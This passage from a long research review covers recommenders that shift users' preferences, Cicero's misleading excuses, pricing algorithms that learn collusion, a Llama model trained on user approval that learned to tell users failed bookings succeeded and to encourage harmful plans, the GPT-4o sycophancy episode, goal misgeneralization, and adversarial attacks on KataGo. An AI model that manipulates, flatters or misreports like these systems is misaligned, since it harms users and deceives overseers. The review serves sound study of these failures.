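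The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimates with experience. It learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out articles to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, although few users clicked on them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It used this strategy in both political directions, including with kinds of user absent from its training. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize.

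The algorithm can change users in this simulation because the designers built in a way to do so. They also chose a version of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, so the experiment comes close to calculating what is optimal in that artificial world. It doesn't show that a large neural network trained on messy data would find the same strategy. A simple alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar total reward. Tampering therefore gained little, yet the algorithm settled on it each time the researchers retrained it.

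Carroll and colleagues wanted to detect such effects before a company deploys a recommender. They train a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network infers each user's preferences and predicts how they will develop, so designers can simulate how users would respond to a recommender that nobody has used yet. The designers then need a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use both the preferences that users started with and those they would have developed if they had received random recommendations. The second standard stands in for how people's tastes would develop naturally.

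They tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 recorded sequences of ten choices each. A penalized version of each recommender maximized the sum of three scores for how well its items matched users' current, initial, and "natural" preferences. The table shows the results for recommenders trained and scored using the simulated users' true preferences.

| Total match with users' preferences | One-click | Long-horizon | One-click, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
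|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations would have had negative average value to users if their tastes had not changed. It shifted almost all users towards the same narrow range of preferences. The one-click recommender shifted them in the same direction but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem in this simulation without removing it.

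The penalty worked but reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though a company would notice it. Engagement fell by about 30% for the long-horizon recommender, to below what the unpenalized one-click version achieved. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained on predicted rather than true preferences, where the sum of the three scores was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

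As with the artificial news site, the researchers chose a setting in which influencing users would benefit the recommender. Their simulated users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to serve. Real people may not be like this, and they can also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less whenever their opinions have drifted too far from where they began. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions stay far enough from their original views, these users eventually stop clicking altogether, and the recommender can then influence them only through friends who keep clicking.

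### Do deployed recommenders do this?

Some large companies use reinforcement learning for recommendations. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that brought significant gains in practice. But many recommenders still optimize for clicks and other immediate reactions. Outsiders rarely know how much of a feed comes from a policy that plans ahead, so it's hard to say how many people are exposed to the incentive studied in these simulations.

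Even a recommender that doesn't plan ahead can have surprising effects on people. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. The platform's ranking system predicts how long a user will watch each candidate video and whether they will like or share it. It combines these predictions into a score and shows the user the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos.

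In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign to encourage people to go to bed, using short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' scores for a random 10% of users until each user had been shown one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

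Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data on how much they liked it. The campaign forced it to show them more, they responded, and the system then recommended more of the same. The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is inferred from later changes in the feeds. If it's right, a campaign against late-night viewing helped the system learn how to keep people watching. This could happen without the system working against the campaign, because it kept learning from what people watched.

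Experiments show that feeds can change political opinions as well as viewing time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Bocconi University, where Gauthier works. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with.

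Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. A plausible reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through it. Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and that its users were more likely to start following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts someone follows, so it would preserve part of that change. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta found that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. That result is less reassuring if we consider that turning an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo its earlier effects.

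None of this shows that X's algorithm gained anything by changing people's minds. It may have promoted posts that got reactions, with the change in opinion as a by-product. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* suggests looking for a system that accepts fewer clicks now to get more later, and does so only with users on whom this works. A system that only fits its recommendations to people's clicks has no incentive to do this. Comparing two whole feeds can't reveal the pattern. Researchers would need to see the order of a system's recommendations to individual users, and ideally what it would have recommended if it couldn't influence them.

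*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds without the platform's help. Moving posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up the feed increased hostility between political camps, and moving them down reduced it. The paper also reports its own controlled experiment, in which combining engagement rewards with personalized ranking made people's consumption more extreme.

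*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users, whom survey companies recruited in the months before the 2024 US election. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. The experiment found that such rankings can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. This counts somewhat against the idea that platforms polarize people because it is profitable. If a feed can be less polarizing and just as engaging, an optimizer gains little by polarizing its users, at least over the months such an experiment lasts. Existing feeds may have ended up more divisive than their objective requires.

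### Allies and competitors

In some games, influencing other people is part of the task. Diplomacy is a board game in which players control European powers before the First World War, form alliances, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022 Meta introduced two agents, Diplodocus, which plays a version without talking, and Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates in English. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who was involved in Cicero's development, described both agents to Dharna and colleagues.

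In one game Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into Austrian home territory, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets, which suggested it had plans elsewhere, and repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support they didn't need. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate and left Austria a little exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

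Cicero's designers trained it not to state false plans, partly because a player who lies too often loses everyone's trust. But it still misled people in other ways. When it was about to betray someone, it drafted messages that were honest about its intentions, and a filter rejected them all as bad strategy, so Cicero sent nothing. If it still needed the other player afterwards, it would often apologize and say it hadn't seen their message in time. Zijlstra recalls that people usually accepted this excuse, as long as Cicero didn't use it on them repeatedly.

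These are one player's recollections, and it's easy to read too much into them. Diplodocus may have intended to cooperate before it saw an opening. Betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so neither agent broke the game's rules. Still, Cicero's case shows how little a rule against lying covers. The rule applied to what Cicero said about its plans, but a filter that selected for strategic advantage decided whether it said anything. Cicero probably learned the excuse from its training data, where people often say something similar after a silence.

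Much simpler agents can also learn to manage each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents trained independently kept betraying each other. When researchers built agents that took into account how their actions would affect what the opponent learned, the agents discovered tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and betraying only an opponent who has betrayed you. A later system of this kind discovered a form of extortion that game theorists had first described at most a decade or so earlier.

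Economists worry about the same thing in markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they consistently learned to charge more than they would have under competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Human cartels punish cheating in the same way, which keeps prices high by making undercutting unprofitable. However, the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and few real firms could experiment with their prices for that long.

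Evidence from real markets is less direct. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from changes in pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This is what one would expect from collusion, but the researchers couldn't examine the software itself.

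Language models can set high prices without any such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed models to set prices that would maximize long-run profit. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, at consumers' expense, and harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. Part of the reason seems to be that the models avoided price cuts that could start a price war. The Q-learning programs had to discover this risk by trial and error, but a language model can learn about it from the extensive writing on the subject.

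### Training language models on users' approval

A recommender and a chat assistant differ in almost every way, including their training data, available actions and reward, so it is more informative to keep the assistant and change only what it is rewarded for. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from users played by other language models.

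There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about things like drug use or violence, and rated it highly if it supported what they wanted to do. In the second, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the third, users asked political questions and liked answers that agreed with them. In the fourth, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see this unless the model told them.

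Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, though it sometimes gave advice about harmful actions. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage the drug use and the violence, leave out the drawbacks of smoking, agree with extreme political views, and say that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

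Not every user would realistically reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognize these users from background information and encourage their harmful plans, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main setup, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Such tests are unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

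The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harm only a little, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, a model trained this way stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of their trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

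Williams and colleagues asked a model trained on the therapy conversations to write out its reasoning, which nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but they do not treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

These results complicate the earlier point about horizons. The model learned to flatter and deceive even though it was trained over only one or two turns of conversation, because a lie about a booking gets a thumbs-up immediately. Exploratory runs of up to ten turns were too unstable to make it noticeably more harmful. A model needs a long horizon to learn to change a person in ways that raise its ratings much later. Of these results, the smoking conversations come closest to this, because the model's advice affects what the user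 does, and the user's good mood then raises later ratings.

The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users would reward, and they acknowledge that the smoking conversations in particular are unrealistic. The experiment shows what a model learns if some people reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

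OpenAI accidentally ran one large test with real users when it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

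OpenAI's checks before the launch had mostly looked good. The small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its launch checks and went ahead. Three days after the rollout was complete, OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the answers, which was much the same thing that the new signal rewarded.

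The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks that several of these changes may have contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval. The resulting behavior went in the same direction as what Williams and colleagues produced but was much milder, presumably because approval was only one signal among several. In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret. But if training maximizes long-term satisfaction directly, it also creates the incentive that worried Carroll and colleagues, which is to satisfy users by changing what satisfies them.

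On this evidence, manipulation comes mostly from the objective rather than the architecture. Training Llama on approval changed its behavior within a few rounds but left its architecture the same. Q-learning tables and language models have little in common, yet both learned to exploit people when that earned reward. What a system starts with still matters because it determines which methods are available to it. The recommender on the artificial news site could choose from only three kinds of article. Cicero and Llama had learned from human text, so they could already make excuses and offer false reassurance.

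The information a system has about the person judging it also matters. Williams and colleagues note that companies usually train assistants on ratings from paid workers, and that the model has no information about these workers. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on the average rater, not ones that suit a particular person's weaknesses. Training directly on users' ratings removes that protection, especially when the assistant has access to earlier conversations.

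## Do these agents have goals, or only well-trained habits?

The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting targets for points, but that doesn't show that it represented points as a goal. Training could have produced a program that finds the targets and steers toward them, or one that steers left whenever the screen looks a certain way. The two would drive identically as long as the targets kept reappearing in the same places. If someone moved the targets, the first program would look for them, while the second would keep circling where they used to be.

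Psychologists make a similar distinction in people and animals. As Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) summarize it in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, habits run automatically and depend little on whether their result is still worth having, while in goal-directed behavior, people and animals choose actions for their outcomes.

An agent with a goal should make consistent choices in unfamiliar situations and find another way when something blocks its usual route. If it plans ahead, researchers should also be able to find the plan inside the network, alter it, and see the behavior change to match. Some trained agents have passed each of these tests. Others, including some of the strongest, have failed in ways that look much more like habit.

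### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went competently to the end of the level.

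Unlike in the boat race, the reward here had no flaw. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss it much less often. Even without that change, the agent missed the coin a little less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had learned something about coins.

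Other agents made similar mistakes. One learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

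Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that would separate such cases from mere confusion. They ask which of two stories better predicts the agent's path τ. In the "agent" story, it is pursuing some reward R. In the "device" story, it is following some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules d

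Here η is how plausible each reward or rule seemed beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and, on average, assuming that it pursues a reward predicts its behavior better than assuming that it follows a rule.

A toy example shows how much depends on η. Suppose an agent on an open grid, with four possible moves at each step, walks five steps to the right and stops at a door. If all rules are equally plausible, the chance that a randomly chosen rule produces this path is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. If the agent might instead be heading for any of ten places, and would take the shortest path 90% of the time, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the goal explanation scores far higher. But if we had given the simple rule "always go right" a probability of 0.1, the device explanation would score about 0.1, slightly higher than the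 goal explanation.

The CoinRun agent is hard to classify for the same reason. It jumped over obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it wasn't replaying a memorized sequence of button presses. Still, "keep going right and jump when something is in the way" could be a fairly simple habit. The researchers computed the two probabilities only in a small grid world. In CoinRun, they relied on finding a plausible goal that fit the behavior, and on follow-up tests that favored "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the part that estimates future reward did, which makes it harder to say that the network as a whole had one goal.

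Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected a wider set of cases. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected penalty after penalty, even though its own past rewards were among the things it could observe. (When they turned its view upside down instead, it simply got stuck, which is a failure of capability.)

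An agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. One version trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Another version trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, and it switched to apples at that point.

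The same failure can appear without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher learned to ask for the unknown values before answering. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It's a stretch to say Gopher wanted to ask questions, but the case meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires only that the model could do the intended task and that its behavior fits some other task instead. They state that a model needs no internal representation of a goal to qualify. Goal misgeneralization in their sense therefore describes behavior, and habits can produce it.

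### Preferences in a maze

A single odd choice has many possible explanations, so it helps to give an agent many choices and check whether they are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 went on to train on a second. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each one first over 100 attempts. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

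They tested whether one score per object could explain an agent's choices, using the formula

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two objects. If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. An agent that favored A over B, B over C and C over A would fit no set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get half.

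Nothing in training required this consistency, since these agents had only seen one object at a time. But an agent without foresight would also rank objects consistently if it simply moved towards whatever looked most like its old target. The result counts against the idea that agents act randomly outside their training, but it doesn't show whether they represent the outcome of going to one object rather than another.

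Brown and Young also found that agents were still attracted to features of the first object after the second stage of training, even if the second object didn't share them. When the two objects did share a feature, such as being red, agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the second object's new feature. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences.

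Brown and Young predicted these effects with a simple model that uses a few numbers to represent how much an agent values each feature, and simulates how training on each object changes those values. The model's predictions fit the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. But the preferences may not carry over to other agents. Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

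### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Finding out whether an agent looks ahead requires examining its network. Sokoban is a good game for this because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares and can't pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure like MuZero's.

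Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe was trained to predict whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another to predict whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network was already computing this information. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

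Bush and colleagues then watched the routes develop. The network extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it first drew an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the most important test was to change the plan. The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the agent's internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and the start of the long route as its next direction. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. When the agent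 had to push a box along the route, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked in only about 4% to 34% of attempts.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each hold a map of the board for one direction of movement. High activity at a square means a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. Learned connections extend each path one square at a time, going straight where possible and turning otherwise. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same connections carry back along the path. This erases the path's last few steps and lets an alternative take over.

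When the researchers erased the information that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. They found similar mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

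The Sokoban result is the best evidence that trial and error alone can produce something that deserves to be called a plan. But the case is a favorable one, because players who don't plan do badly at Sokoban, and the agent's type of network has a memory laid out like the board and runs several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other type of network and one other game, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A plan to push boxes onto targets also doesn't imply any aim beyond the current level.

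### Blind spots in Go programs

Go programs should be the clearest examples of goal-directed agents. They search ahead, choose moves that improve their chance of winning, and beat every human at normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

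The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, yet it won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 lines of play per move, more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million lines, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. A player captures connected stones by occupying every empty point next to them. Most human players would see the danger in time to respond, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to do this without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after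 giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several other top programs the same way.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attack stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each. A new ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 lines of search. It won 27% at 65,536 lines, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The developers added examples of this attack to KataGo's training, but another variant won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 lines.

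In the second defense, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at the highest level of search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 lines of search but only 4% at 4,096, so this defense did make attacks harder. The third defense replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, noted that this attacker and the new one from the second defense both still targeted rings.

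These variants look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to stop. The programs seem to have learned many particular patterns instead of the general idea that an opponent can surround a ring. This supports the view that even superhuman skill can rest on something like habit.

KataGo's losses to adversarial attacks are weak evidence against its having goals. It badly misjudged the position and evaluated it as winning, so it had no reason to defend. The attacks do show that having a goal doesn't guarantee pursuing it well across a whole game, and that an agent can search extensively without detecting that its evaluation is wrong.

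### When the game gets easier

An agent's failure is harder to excuse when the game has become easier. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that had learned to rely on this clue. When the researchers froze the opponent's paddle while the ball was coming back, the agents played worse, although the ball moved as before. A common method for showing which parts of the screen affect an agent's choice had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed reassuring.

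Blüml and colleagues made many such changes to Atari games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts that stand between a mother and her child. They also had about 130 people practice an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play a changed version. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games tested. Even IMPALA, the most adaptable type of deep learning agent, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

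The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figures don't show how agents cope with a typical change. IMPALA still scored above the human level on average across a larger set of changes. The agents had also trained on only one unchanging version of each game, so nothing in training taught them to ignore the opponent's paddle. In CoinRun, adding a little well-chosen variety in training made a large difference.

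*HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same set of modified games, says that shortcut learning in reinforcement learning is called goal misgeneralization. That blurs the distinction Langosco and colleagues were trying to draw between agents that skillfully pursue the wrong goal and agents that stop acting skillfully. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin but still crossed the level skillfully. The behavior of an agent that can't return a ball once the opponent's paddle stops moving is better described as a habit that stopped working, because the agent isn't skillfully pursuing any other goal.

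### Measuring language models

Language models pose a different problem. People can tell them what the goal is, so researchers can ask how hard a model works towards it. Everitt and colleagues calculate a model's goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm and it actually reaches 17 cm, then GD is 2/3. A weak model can score 1 by doing as well as it is able to.

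Estimating R* is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately. In the tower task, the model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. They first asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks using estimates with those errors.

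Most of the eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked roughly the same from task to task, and ranked similarly in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. The measure therefore seems to capture a fairly stable disposition.

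A low score may reflect competing goals rather than a lack of goals. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measuring. The results are also dated, since Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behavior and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model reasoned in words and then moved one step at a time through mazes written as text. It did worse in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the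 goal every time.

The model also picked up a key in 17% of attempts when there was no door for it to open, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that keys usually mean progress in the games people write about, and that this association competed with the instructions. If so, the model had carried over a habit from human text.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry, often with missing walls, but they showed the model and its goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests the model often pursued the goal with a faulty map, much as KataGo pursued a win with faulty judgment. Some of these matches would occur by chance, however, because there are only four possible moves and often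 more than one is right.

The evidence for plans was weaker than in Sokoban. After the model had finished reasoning, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time. Before it reasoned, a probe could correctly predict all of its first five moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But editing the model's internal activity changed its behavior only when the researchers edited every layer at once, at particular points in the text. So the researchers could read part of a plan but couldn't show that it controlled the moves.

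### Why the scores don't share a scale

These methods all concern goals, but they measure different things.

| Measure | Where the goal comes from | What a high score means | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (Langosco and colleagues) | Inferred from behavior | Pursuing some reward predicts the path better than a fixed rule does | Which rules seemed plausible beforehand |
| Preference scores (Brown and Young) | Inferred from many choices | Choices between objects are consistent | Simple attraction to familiar features |
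| Editing plans (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues) | The rules of the game | Changing the plan changes the behavior | Little, but it needs a plan that researchers can find |
| Use of ability (Everitt and colleagues) | The prompt | The model does as well as its abilities allow | Competing goals; poor estimates of ability |
| Behavior plus probes (Arghal and colleagues) | The prompt | Moves fit the model's own map of the maze | Inaccurate probes; chance matches |

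*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a formula that could in principle apply to any system. Given a utility function, such as +1 if a mouse gets some cheese and −1 if it doesn't, the formula measures how well we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it acts on that function. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because neither result looks accidental. Everitt and colleagues object that measures of this kind mix up goal-directedness with ability, since a clumsy mouse that is trying hard would score low.

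Their own measure avoids that problem but is hard to apply to game agents. It relies on giving a model parts of a task separately, and an Atari agent can't take instructions. Researchers could retrain it on each part, but they would then be testing a different agent. The result also depends on which goal researchers choose. The CoinRun agent would look aimless if they scored it on reaching the coin, but highly goal-directed if they scored it on reaching the end of the level. According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioral measures in general falter when goals are coarse or underspecified.

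Putting both kinds of system in the same maze wouldn't fully solve this. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, and it picked up the key 67% of the time. Brown and Young ran a similar test, counting how often an agent went to one object instead of another. But the prompt had told the language model where to go, so picking up the key counts as a distraction. The maze agents had only their training and no instructions, so the same 67% from one of them would count as a preference.

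## Why do chat assistants behave differently?

The language model that picked up useless keys probably learned the habit from human text, while the CoinRun agent learned from reward to run past the coin. The usual explanation for why assistants look milder than game agents starts with the fact that an assistant learns most of its abilities by imitating people, so it also picks up human habits and norms.

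### Learning by imitation

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) asks why an AI system produces a particular step of a skillful plan, since random outputs almost never add up to competent behavior. For a current language model, Byrnes's answer is mostly ("99%") that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. For a system that learned to act from reward, the answer is that the step belongs to a plan that the system pursues because of past rewards.

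The argument rests on pretraining, which turns observations directly into behavior. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes points out that human brains don't work this way. Hearing a word involves predicting a sound, while saying it involves sending commands to the mouth, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People imitate each other only when something makes them want to. They may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

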